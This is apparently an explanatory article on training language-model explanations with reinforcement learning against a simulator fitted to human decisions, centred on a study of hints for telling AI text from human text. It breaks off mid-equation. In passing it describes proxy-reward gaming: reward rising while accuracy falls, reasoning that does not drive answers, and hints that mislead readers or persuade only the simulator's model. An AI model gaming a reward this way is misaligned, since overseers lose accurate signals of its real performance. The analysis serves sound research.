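# Training AI explanations against a learned model of human decisions

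## Why a model of people is used to train explanations

Language models often write explanations for people making decisions, such as a moderator judging a post, a loan officer reading an application, or a student wondering whether to believe an answer. Developers can train a model to write explanations that lead to better decisions, but training requires a score for every explanation the model tries. The obvious score is whether people decide correctly after reading the explanation. Scoring every attempt this way would take far more human judgements than a research group can usually gather. Researchers can instead fit a second model to recorded human decisions and use its predictions as the score.

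### One decision, written out

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built the fullest version of this approach so far in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. In their main task, a volunteer reads a short social-media post on a web page and chooses between two buttons, human-written and AI-written. In one post, the writer has just finished a biology degree and asks whether to apply for entry-level research jobs that require one to three years of experience. A box under the post shows a language model's hints on what to look for, including first-person pronouns, conversational markers such as "Hello all!", and details about the degree. Shu and colleagues deliberately kept a verdict out of the hints because they expected readers to anchor on it.

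The post is the case $x$, the hints are the explanation $e$, and the button the person presses is the action $a$. The correct answer is the ground-truth label $y$, which the trainers know and the decision-maker does not. A utility function $U(a,y)$ measures how good it is to take action $a$ when the truth is $y$. Here it is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Other tasks need a less symmetric utility function. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give the example of a physician deciding whether to perform a biopsy. Performing it scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping it scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1 in either case.

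People differ, so the same post with the same hints will produce both answers. Write $P_H(a \mid x,e)$ for the share of the target population that would choose each action. The language model in training is the explanation policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. What the trainers want to maximise is the expected utility of people's decisions:

$$J_H(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(a,y)\,], \qquad (x,y)\sim D, \quad e\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x), \quad a\sim P_H(\cdot\mid x,e)$$

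$J_H$ is the average utility over many repetitions of a process in which a post and its label are drawn from the dataset $D$, the policy writes hints for the post, and a person from the population makes a decision. If the utility is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, the average over people who read one post and its hints is $P_H(a=y \mid x,e)$, the chance that a reader gets this post right, and $J_H$ is human decision accuracy.

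The difficulty is in $P_H$, and there is a theoretical reason why cleverer analysis of the text cannot remove it. Guo and colleagues proved that an ideal reader who already has the case and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. This reader knows exactly how cases and labels are related and updates by Bayes' rule, so the hints only repeat what the post already contains. Real readers, including volunteers on a website, overlook cues or draw the wrong conclusions from them, and an explanation can help only by correcting such failures. Its value therefore depends on what real readers do with it, which nobody can work out from the post, the hints and the label alone.

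### Reinforcement learning and proxy rewards

Reinforcement learning can raise a quantity like $J_H$ without any account of how the reader reached a decision, because it needs only a number for each output, called the reward. The policy generates several explanations for the same case, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward explanations more likely and low-reward ones less likely. The updated policy then generates new explanations, and the cycle repeats. Shu and colleagues used a variant called group relative policy optimization, which compares each explanation with the others in its group. They used groups of eight explanations per post.

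Without a brake, this procedure pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, including strange text that happens to score well. Trainers usually add a KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), a charge for moving away from the starting model. The full training objective in the text-detection task is

$$J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,e,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)) - \gamma\,\mathrm{len}(e)\,]$$

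where $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(e\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e\mid x)$ over explanations that the trained policy writes. Suppose training has made some explanation ten times as likely as it was at the start. It contributes $\log 10$, about 2.3, and at the setting used here, $\beta = 0.04$, that costs about 0.09 of reward. The last term charges 0.001 per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the hints short.

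The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't ensure that $r$ rewards the right changes. A proxy reward is a computable score that trainers use in place of the quantity they want, and it can rise during training without that quantity improving. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

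### What it would cost to ask people

Why not avoid the proxy and let people supply the reward? The dataset of Shu and colleagues holds 4,520 texts, half of them by people and half AI rewrites, and a quarter of these, 1,130, went to reinforcement learning. The policy wrote 8 explanations per text on each pass and made 3 passes:

$$1{,}130 \times 8 \times 3 = 27{,}120 \text{ explanations}$$

With one reader per explanation, the reward shows little more than whether that reader answered correctly. In an earlier stage, the researchers collected an average of 3.9 human decisions for each pairing of a text with an explanation. At that rate, the training run would need about 106,000 decisions. It took 2,452 unpaid volunteers four months to supply 21,263, so a single run would take around twenty months at the same pace, with no allowance for failed runs or a second choice of $\beta$. The rewards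 would still be imprecise, because with four readers per explanation, the standard error on the share who answer correctly is about 25 percentage points when the true share is a half. The policy also couldn't write its next batch until readers had scored the last one.

Learning directly on real users is risky as well as expensive. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the algorithm has to try out actions on users before it knows their effects. They instead recorded 142 people making decisions with four kinds of assistance, chosen at random, and used the records to compute which kind to show to whom and when. In two later experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, the policies optimised for accuracy improved people's accuracy. Records can cover all four kinds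 of assistance, but an explanation policy writes free text, and nearly everything it tries is something no participant has read.

### Rewarding the model's own accuracy

Most language model training uses rewards that are easier to obtain. Verma distinguishes training against a program, such as an exact-match check on the answer, from training against a learned judge of what people like. Both methods can be used to train explanations.

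The program check is the simpler of the two. Shu and colleagues ran a version of it for comparison, in which the policy writes its hints and then its own verdict on the post, and receives +1 if the verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. The resulting model classified 85.6% of test texts correctly, but people who read its hints were right 54.7% of the time, on a task where guessing gives 50%. The reward does not depend on the reader's action $a$, so training does not push the model to convey what it has detected.

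The text a model writes may not even affect its own answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only the final answer, and tested the reasoning it wrote before answering. They cut the reasoning short at successive points and measured how far the probability of the final answer changed. They also gave the reasoning to a second model, with and without the question, to measure whether it was enough to determine an answer. By the end of training, the first measure had fallen on 19 tasks and the second on 17. Where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well. But on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, both measures reliably rose too.

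The first of these tests concerns faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects the reasons for the AI's output. Faithfulness differs from usefulness to a reader. A model might recognise AI text by faint statistical patterns across hundreds of word choices, and an accurate list of them would be faithful but useless to a volunteer with a minute to spare. A hint about suspiciously even paragraphs might help that volunteer even if the model based its judgement on something else. Yu and colleagues make a related point about outside checkers, that a chain of reasoning can be easy to verify but have no causal effect on the answer, or can produce the answer but omit steps a checker needs. $J_H$ contains no term for faithfulness, so a policy that maximises it may or may not produce faithful explanations.

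Good performance doesn't guarantee readability either. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) reports a tension between how well a model performs on grade-school mathematics and how easily human judges can follow its solutions.

### Rewarding what people like

The learned judge at least involves people, who see two explanations and pick the one they like better. Researchers then fit a preference reward model to these choices, and the model gives each explanation a score $s$ that serves as the reward. The usual form, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer $e_1$ to $e_2$ at $\sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

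Shu and colleagues collected 18,891 such comparisons from 1,819 people and trained a policy on them. The training met its own standard, since people chose the trained explanations over the original ones in 62.2% of 550 new comparisons. But people who read the trained explanations classified only 54.3% of texts correctly. One possible reason is that participants' choices depended little on whether the hints were right. When an AI-written post had one set of hints pointing toward AI authorship and another toward a human, participants chose the correct set 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance. (A language model labeled which way the hints pointed, so this figure depends on its labels.) Length affected choices more. An explanation that was more than 50 words longer than the alternative was chosen 58.7% of the time.

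Even before language models wrote explanations, researchers had found that people may like explanations that don't help them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge the fat content of meals from photographs, with advice from a simulated AI that was right three times in four. Some explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and others showed four similar meals. Of the participants who saw both, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the similar meals. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, so the lists' disadvantage showed up only when the AI's advice was wrong.

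A follow-up, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tested designs that made people think, for instance by asking for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion. Participants had to find the ingredient richest in carbohydrates. When the AI pointed to the wrong one, they found the right one 8% of the time with ordinary explanations and 27% with the more demanding designs (compared with 49% without any AI). Trust and preference correlated negatively with performance on these cases. Average ratings differed less between the two groups of designs than the paper's summary suggests. Participants found the demanding designs more complex, but trust and preference did not differ statistically significantly.

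The most direct test comes from Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They gave 126 people step-by-step plans from language models for solving mathematics and trivia questions. People first said which of two plans would help them more, then worked with one assigned at random. The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one, in accuracy and speed combined, for 52.0% of the mathematics questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions. Six widely used preference reward models did little better, at 51% to 60%. People did about equally well with the plan they had preferred and the plan they had rejected, so individual taste doesn't explain the gap. For example, one basketball problem could be solved by totalling a season's points or by working per game. Most people preferred the plan that used totals, but only 30% of those who used it got the answer on the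 first try, while everyone who used the per-game plan did. Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failures with unhelpful plans. In most of them, the step was correct but the person, or the AI agent doing the same task, carried it out badly. This is another reason not to expect much from rewarding correctness.

The results are less clear for explanations of finished answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 people to judge AI answers to hard science problems, half of them wrong. A one-sided argument for the answer got the best ratings, and 83% of responses called it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer. It raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, but it raised acceptance of right answers by more, so overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 58.3%. Accuracy reached 60.4% with the model's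 raw reasoning, which people rated least helpful, the same as with an explanation that argued both for and against the answer. With 25 people per condition, gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance. The mismatch between how the explanations ranked on ratings and how they ranked on accuracy holds up better.

Sometimes the explanations people like are also the ones that help them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a mismatch in one task and a match in another, using similar methods. On abstract picture puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but left them no more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did. On questions from the American law-school admission test, explanations from a language model had both the highest ratings and the highest accuracy, 72.5% against 48.5% with the prediction alone. In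 *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), people gave higher ratings to explanations that a computational model ranked as better, and those explanations also led to shorter routes in a navigation task. In contrast, *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) reports that counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the AI to make a different prediction, improved task performance but scored lower on satisfaction and simplicity.

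So people's preference for an explanation only sometimes matches how well it helps them decide, and on a new task the only way to learn whether preference can be trusted is to measure decisions. Researchers have done this less often than one might expect, and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that evaluations with human decision-makers still concentrate on trust and reliance. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies that did measure AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from providing an explanation.

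Measuring decisions need not take much more effort than measuring preferences. Shu and colleagues gathered 18,891 comparisons for the preference reward and 21,263 decisions for the decision reward, from the same kind of volunteers. To use decisions as a reward, they had to predict how people would respond to explanations nobody had read, so they fitted a decision simulator, $S_\phi(a \mid x,e)$, to the recorded decisions. They substituted it for $P_H$ in the objective, so that the reward for a new set of hints depends on the predicted chance that a reader presses the right button.

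## Fitting a simulator to 21,263 human judgements

A simulator learns only from the situations its builders recorded, so what it can predict depends on which posts people read and which hints came with them.

### The posts and the hints

To be certain who wrote each post, Shu and colleagues scraped 10,000 texts posted on the discussion site Reddit before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and filtered them down to 2,260 English posts of 50 to 250 words. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then summarised each post in one to three sentences and wrote a new post of about the same length from the summary. Its instructions were to write like an active Reddit user and to avoid familiar signs of AI writing, such as bullet points, emojis, too many em dashes and words in groups of three. Every human post therefore has an AI counterpart on the same subject, and topic and length give readers little help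 in telling the two apart. However, all the AI posts come from one model with one set of instructions, and people may respond differently to other AI text.

The researchers used 60% of the 4,520 texts (2,712) to collect decisions and fit the simulator, 25% to train the explanation policy, and 15% for a final test on new people. They kept each human post and its AI rewrite in the same part so that the final test could not include posts whose counterparts the policy had trained on.

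GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 each wrote hints for the 2,712 texts. Each set had two to six bullet points, each beginning "Look for" and naming a type of phrasing, often with a short quotation. Shu and colleagues chose this format partly because of the worry about anchoring, but also because they wanted hints that readers could scan without tiring and a format that models could follow easily. The prompt included two example posts praising the star sign Taurus, one by an AI and one by a human, with hints from experts. The hints for the AI post mentioned em dashes and paragraphs of similar length, and those for the human post mentioned run-on sentences and vague praise like "great" and "amazing". The prompt did not say whether the new post was by an AI or a human, so a model could write hints that made an AI post look human.

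The three models often picked out the same cues. To keep the hints varied, the researchers kept the two least similar sets for each post, as measured by BERTScore, which compares texts by matching numerical representations of their words. With two different sets on the same post, the simulator can learn the effect of the hints separately from the effect of the post.

### What readers chose

The 2,452 volunteers made their decisions on Northwestern University's *AI or Human?*, a public web page for adults. They were right 51.3% of the time. They pressed "AI-written" for 41.2% of the AI posts and 38.8% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart and leaned toward "human-written" for both.

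Of the three models' hints, GPT's encouraged this lean the most. With GPT's hints, people were right on 66% of human posts and 37% of AI posts. The figures were 59% and 42% with Claude's hints, and 56% and 47% with Gemini's. But the average of the two figures was between 50% and 52% for every model, so no model's hints helped people much more than the others'.

People often score near chance on this kind of task. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) lists one study in which 600 online workers could not tell AI text from human text, and another in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones.

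Readers' accuracy was low, but they were apparently following the hints rather than pressing buttons at random. Shu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify hints by the kind of author they suggested. On AI posts, readers were right 65.3% of the time when the hints suggested an AI author and 37.3% when they suggested a human one. Given the overall accuracy of 41.2% on these posts, only about one decision in seven can have come with hints that suggested the right author, so the hints were usually misleading. Following them made readers less accurate, but a simulator can still use the hints to predict which button people will press.

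### From a post and its hints to a probability

In the simulator, a large language model reads the post and the hints, and five small networks turn its internal state into a prediction. The language model is Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion parameters. Reading its internal state requires access to its weights, whose public release Alibaba Cloud announced in *Qwen3.6-27B* in April 2026. Shu and colleagues kept Qwen's weights fixed and trained only the small networks.

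For each post $x_i$ with hints $e_i$, the researchers put both into a prompt and took the representation that Qwen computes in its final layer, a list of 5,120 numbers called $\mathbf{h}_i$. Each small network computes

$$\hat p_i^{(m)} = \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}_2^{\top}\,\mathrm{GELU}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{h}_i+\mathbf{b}_1)) + b_2\big), \qquad \hat p_i = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\hat p_i^{(m)}$$

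The matrix $\mathbf{W}_1$ condenses the 5,120 numbers to 256. Layer normalisation brings these to a standard scale, and GELU is a smooth function that lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. A weighted sum and the logistic function $\sigma$ then give a probability. Each training step also sets a random fifth of the 256 values to zero (dropout), which makes the network less likely to rely on a few of them. The five networks start from different random weights and are trained on the data in different orders, so averaging them cancels some of their errors. Their average prediction, $\hat p_i$, is the predicted chance that a reader presses "AI-written". The predicted chance of a correct decision is therefore $\hat p_i$ for an AI post and $1-\hat p_i$ for a human post.

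Training adjusts the small networks to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i K_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K_i}\Big[a_{ij}\log\hat p_i+(1-a_{ij})\log(1-\hat p_i)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of text-explanation pairs, $K_i$ is the number of people who judged pair $i$, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 if person $j$ pressed "AI-written" and 0 otherwise. Suppose three out of four people pressed it. A prediction of 75% gives an average loss of 0.56, the lowest possible for this pair. A prediction of 50% gives 0.69 and a prediction of 95% gives 0.79, so an overconfident prediction can have a higher loss than a 50% guess. The formula does not include the correct label $y$, because the networks learn to predict what people choose, whether or not it is right.

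Shu and colleagues did not train the whole of Qwen on the decisions because they were concerned about overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and predicts new ones badly. Even the small networks have about 1.3 million weights each, far more than the roughly 17,000 decisions available for training. Projects that fine-tune whole language models on human behaviour can have much more data. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, used 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments, about 500 times as many as the volunteers supplied here.

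There is also evidence that reading answers from a frozen model's internal state works nearly as well as fine-tuning. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang's *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, whose approach Shu and colleagues followed, used this method to predict how different demographic groups answer opinion questions. Its predictions matched the human distribution 52–66% better than the model's own outputs did. They were competitive with those from fine-tuning and took nearly 300 times less computation.

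But a dataset of this size doesn't rule out fine-tuning. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) used 1,000 choices between gambles described in words, each made by about 31 people. On 100 held-out choices, a fine-tuned GPT-4o predicted the share of people choosing each gamble with a mean squared error of 0.0121, compared with 0.0138 for a small network that took frozen text representations as input. The gap is small, and the two methods used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't settle which would work better for hints. That study also had about eight times as many people per item, which gives a fine-tuned model less noise to memorise.

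### Predicting held-out decisions

Shu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the texts to test the simulator, which had a log loss of 0.57 on them. A version given only the posts had a log loss of 0.67. This means that the full simulator assigned a probability of 57% (geometric mean) to the button people pressed, compared with 51% for the post-only version.

People pressed "AI-written" about 40% of the time, and predicting 40% for every post would score about 0.67, so the post-only score is no better than a constant guess. Nearly all of the simulator's predictive power therefore came from the hints, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use it to train hints.

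A score of 0.57 is harder to judge because the best achievable score is unknown. Readers of the same post and hints disagree, so even a simulator that predicted the exact share of people choosing each button would score above zero. If readers split 74 to 26 on every pair, for example, that simulator would score 0.57, but the true splits are unknown.

The simulator may also be picking up Qwen's own verdict on the post. The 5,120 numbers come from a prompt for Qwen to decide for itself whether the post is AI-generated, with the hints as possible help, and to output 1 or 0, rather than to predict how a reader would respond. The final layer comes just before that output. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) forecast elections from the internal states of language models. They used layers between half and nine-tenths of the way through, avoiding the last layers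 because those are geared to predicting the next word. Here the next word is Qwen's verdict, so the final layer probably contains it.

A separate experiment by Shu and colleagues supports this suspicion. They had Qwen make 21,263 decisions in place of the volunteers, and it was right 76.4% of the time. The same kind of simulator, fitted to Qwen's decisions, had a log loss of 0.15. Qwen's decisions are evidently easy to predict from its internal state, and they are much more accurate than people's.

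This doesn't necessarily harm the simulator, because the small networks learn from human choices and can ignore Qwen's verdict wherever it fails to predict them. The post-only result suggests that Qwen's opinion of a post, by itself, barely helped predict people's choices. The risk comes from hints that change both Qwen's verdict and readers' verdicts, because the networks may learn to treat a change in Qwen's verdict as a sign that readers will change theirs. They would then give too high a score to hints that persuade only Qwen. Researchers could check for this by comparing the simulator with one whose prompt asks for no verdict, or one that reads an earlier layer.

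Language models have trouble keeping their own knowledge out of the people they simulate, even when explicitly instructed to. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models played survey respondents who had supposedly never heard of a given product or organisation. The models still rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented items with similar names. In a separate check, the simulated respondents never claimed to know the real items, so asking them did not reveal the problem. However, the models answered directly, without first being fitted to human decisions, which might have corrected the bias.

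### Telling two explanations apart

Log loss measures the simulator's predictions across all posts, but the policy's training compares eight sets of hints for the same post. The simulator therefore needs to give the better sets higher scores.

Shu and colleagues tested this with the two sets of hints they had for each held-out post. They checked whether the simulator predicted higher accuracy for the set with which people had been more accurate. It scored 64.1%, with half credit when people had been equally accurate with both. On pairs where observed accuracy differed by at least 25 percentage points, it scored 72.4%. The simulator also predicted how much the share of people pressing a given button would differ between the two sets. Those predictions were off by 21 points on average, compared with 25 points for always predicting no difference and 27 for always predicting a 20-point difference.

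These results look modest, but the human data they rest on are very noisy. With only about four decisions per set of hints, the observed share of correct answers has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5/4} = 0.25$, or 25 percentage points, when the true share is a half. Now suppose that two sets of hints for a post both have a true accuracy of 50%, and that different people read them, four for each set. There are 256 equally likely ways for the eight people to be right or wrong. In 56 of them, the first set comes out ahead by one correct answer, in 28 by two, in 8 by three and in 1 by four, and the same holds for the second set. The average gap is therefore

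$$\frac{2\,(56\times 1+28\times 2+8\times 3+1\times 4)}{256\times 4} = \frac{280}{1024}\approx 0.27$$

So two equally good explanations look 27 points apart on average. The gap is smaller when readers agree more, falling to 23 points if both sets have a true accuracy of 75% and to 14 points if both have a true accuracy of 90%.

Looking only at gaps of 25 points or more does little to remove this noise. With four readers each, two sets of hints either tie or differ by at least 25 points, and equally good sets would pass the threshold 73% of the time. (The number of readers varied somewhat, so smaller gaps do occur in the data. With five readers each, the smallest is 20 points.)

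The noise also lowers the score that any simulator could get. Imagine a perfect one that always knows which explanation is truly better. With four readers per explanation, the binomial distribution gives the following scores:

| True accuracy with the two explanations | Chance that they tie | Perfect simulator's score, half credit for ties | Perfect simulator's score, gaps of 25 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
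| 50% and 50% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% and 45% | 26% | 61% | 65% |
| 60% and 40% | 23% | 71% | 77% |
| 70% and 30% | 14% | 87% | 93% |

The scores, 64.1% and 72.4%, both fall between the rows for a 10-point and a 20-point difference. A perfect simulator could have produced them if the explanations typically differed by that much, and a mediocre one could have if they differed by more. The average error of 21 points is ambiguous for the same reason. If the true rates were around 75%, even perfect predictions would miss the observed differences by about 23 points, so most of the reported error could come from sampling noise in the human judgements. The tests do show that the simulator ranks explanations better than chance, but they can't show how much better it could be or whether its ranking is right for any particular post.

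Researchers can estimate how much of the disagreement between a model and people comes from noise of this kind. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimated this for people's ratings of how safe places look in images. It splits the raters of each image into two random halves and measures how well the halves' average ratings agree. From this it calculates a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation with the human averages that any model could achieve. The ceiling was 0.74 with an average of 7.4 ratings per image, and the same formula gives about 0.62 for four ratings. The same method would work for hints, though the figures would differ.

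A more direct remedy is to ask more people about fewer explanations. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons between two models judged against human ratings. For many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item were too few, and with a fixed budget, collecting up to 100 ratings on each of fewer items could give more reproducible results. They also cite earlier work that recommends the opposite for training data, where it may be more useful to have more items with a single rating each. If so, spreading the decisions thinly was reasonable for fitting the simulator but not for testing it. If the held-out fifth's roughly 4,250 decisions had covered just 53 posts, each set of hints would have had 40 readers, and the standard error would have fallen from 25 points to 8.

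Forty readers might still be too few, because the volunteers made 8.7 decisions each on average, and someone who habitually presses "human-written" affects the results for every post they see. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that taking such habits into account raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset.

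Ranking is probably harder during the policy's training than it was in these tests. The held-out comparisons used hints from two models that the researchers had chosen for being dissimilar. The eight sets of hints that the policy writes for a post all come from one model, so the true differences between them are likely to be smaller.

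## Training the explanations and testing them on new people

After fitting the simulator, Shu and colleagues froze it and used it to score hints for the 1,130 posts they had set aside for training the explanation policy. They call the whole method HD-RL. The policy starts as Qwen 3.6, the model whose internal state the simulator uses, and training changes only a small set of added weights. A frozen copy of the original Qwen turns each post and its new hints into the 5,120 numbers the simulator needs, and also serves as the reference model for the KL penalty.

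### The reward and the missing label

The reward is the logarithm of the predicted chance that a reader presses the right button:

$$r(x,e,y)=\log q, \qquad q = S_\phi(a=y\mid x,e)$$

The reward is negative and approaches zero as predicted accuracy approaches 100%. A predicted accuracy of 50% gives a reward of −0.69, and 80% gives −0.22. The training objective subtracts the KL penalty and a penalty of 0.001 per token from this reward.

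The label $y$ is used in the reward but is not in the policy's prompt, which contains only the post, the formatting rules and a request to tell the reader what to focus on. The label determines which of the simulator's two probabilities becomes the reward. Hints that lead readers to press "AI-written" score well if the post is by an AI and badly if it is by a person. The policy can therefore get high rewards across many posts only by learning to tell from a post's text which hints suit it. A new post comes with no label or reward, so the hints depend on what the policy can infer about who wrote it. Qwen seems able to make this inference, since it was right 76.4% of the time when given the volunteers' task. Putting the label in the prompt would make training easier, but the resulting policy would be useless on a post whose author is unknown.

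### One update, worked through

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems. It converts the rewards in a group into advantages, which say how far each output is above or below the group's average:

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four equally long sets of hints for one post (the real runs used eight sets). The log rewards average −0.446, with a standard deviation of 0.175. The last column shows the advantages if the reward were predicted accuracy instead of its log.

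| Hints | Predicted accuracy | Log reward | Advantage | Advantage without the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.41 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.7 | −0.36 | +0.51 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.8 | −0.22 | +1.27 | +1.34 |

The update makes C and especially D more likely, and A and B less likely. B becomes less likely even though the simulator predicts that it will beat guessing, because the other hints for this post are better on average. Every token in a set of hints gets the same advantage, so an unhelpful bullet point in D becomes more likely along with the good ones. Over many posts, these accidental effects should mostly cancel out.

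A drawback of dividing by the standard deviation is that tiny differences in predicted accuracy push the policy about as hard as large ones. If the four predicted accuracies were 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63, the advantages would run from −1.35 to +1.33, almost as in the table. This is a problem because the simulator is least likely to have ranked the hints correctly when it scores them almost equally. Length also matters more in such a group. Going from 0.62 to 0.63 adds 0.016 to the reward, which 16 extra tokens would cancel, whereas it would take 134 extra tokens to cancel the gain from going from 0.7 to 0.8.

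How far can the policy move before the KL penalty stops it? *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, includes the standard derivation of the policy that best trades reward against this penalty. It multiplies each output's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With the log reward, the length charge and $\beta=0.04$, the result for a training post is

$$\pi^*(e\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e\mid x)\; q^{25}\; e^{-\mathrm{len}(e)/40}$$

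This multiplies the starting ratio of D's probability to C's by 28, and the ratio of D's to A's by about 127,000. Every 28 extra tokens halve an explanation's probability. So 0.04 is a light penalty, and three passes over 1,130 posts probably end well before the policy reaches this optimum. *DeepSeekMath* used the same coefficient but applied the penalty separately, after dividing the rewards by their standard deviation. If Shu and colleagues did the same, the penalty is even lighter, because dividing by 0.175 makes the differences in reward almost six times as large.

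### What the logarithm changes

Shu and colleagues list the log in the reward as a limitation, because the goal is accuracy and the log penalises low predicted accuracy more heavily. Raising predicted accuracy from 20% to 25% increases the log reward as much as raising it from 80% to 100%. The log never changes which hints rank highest for a single post with a known label, since it rises whenever predicted accuracy does, but it can change which policy ranks highest across posts. If one policy's hints give 60% accuracy on every post and another's give 90% on half the posts and 35% on the rest, the second policy has a higher average accuracy (62.5%) but a lower average log reward (−0.58 compared with −0.51).

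The difference between rewarding accuracy and rewarding log probability matters more when the policy has to guess the label. Take a group of similar-looking posts, 70% of them by an AI, and let $s$ be the share of readers whom the hints lead to press "AI-written". Average accuracy on these posts is $0.7s+0.3(1-s)$, which is highest at $s=1$, so a reward equal to predicted accuracy would favour the most persuasive hints. The average log reward is $0.7\log s+0.3\log(1-s)$, which is highest at $s=0.7$. Hints that lead 90% of readers to press "AI-written" give 66% accuracy and an average log reward of −0.76. Hints that lead 70% to press it give 58% accuracy but a better log reward, −0.61. The two rewards can therefore rank hints in opposite orders when the label is uncertain. The hints favoured by the log reward are less accurate on average, but they mislead fewer readers on the posts where the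 hints suggest the wrong label.

Shu and colleagues leave a direct comparison of the two rewards to future work. The closest evidence comes from Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained models to write out reasoning before answering, and rewarded either the probability the model then assigned to the correct answer or the log of that probability. The two rewards led to similar success rates on mathematics problems with short answers. But the models trained on plain probability did far worse on a measure that heavily penalises giving a correct answer a very low probability, while those trained on the log did well on both. That fits the calculation above. (Plain probability failed on long answers because the chance of an exact match was almost zero, but that problem doesn't arise with only two buttons.) Removing the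 log from HD-RL might therefore change average accuracy very little and still make the wrong hints more misleading. However, in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments the same model wrote and read the reasoning, so training changed the reader too.

Even without the log, GRPO would not maximise average accuracy exactly. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that with right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximise roughly the arcsine of the square root of the success rate. They see no reason to prefer any such transformation to the plain success rate, but say the practical effects across many questions are hard to guess.

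### The test with 1,277 readers

For the final test, Shu and colleagues recruited 1,277 people through the same website. They made 14,789 decisions on the 678 posts reserved for it, half of them written by people and half by an AI. The site assigned each participant to one of seven groups. One group saw no hints, one saw hints from the untrained Qwen, and one saw hints from Qwen with a longer prompt. That prompt contained instructions to help non-expert readers and labelled examples of hints whose earlier readers had been right 100% or 20% of the time. The other four groups saw hints from trained policies: HD-RL, the own-accuracy policy, the preference-trained policy, and a version of HD-RL whose simulator had learned from Qwen's decisions instead of people's.

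People made different numbers of decisions, and some posts were harder than others, so the researchers estimated accuracy with a mixed-effects logistic model:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(Z_{ij}=1)=\beta_0+\beta_{c_i}+\beta_{\mathrm{AI}}\,y_j+\delta_{c_i}y_j+\beta_t t_{ij}+u_i+v_j$$

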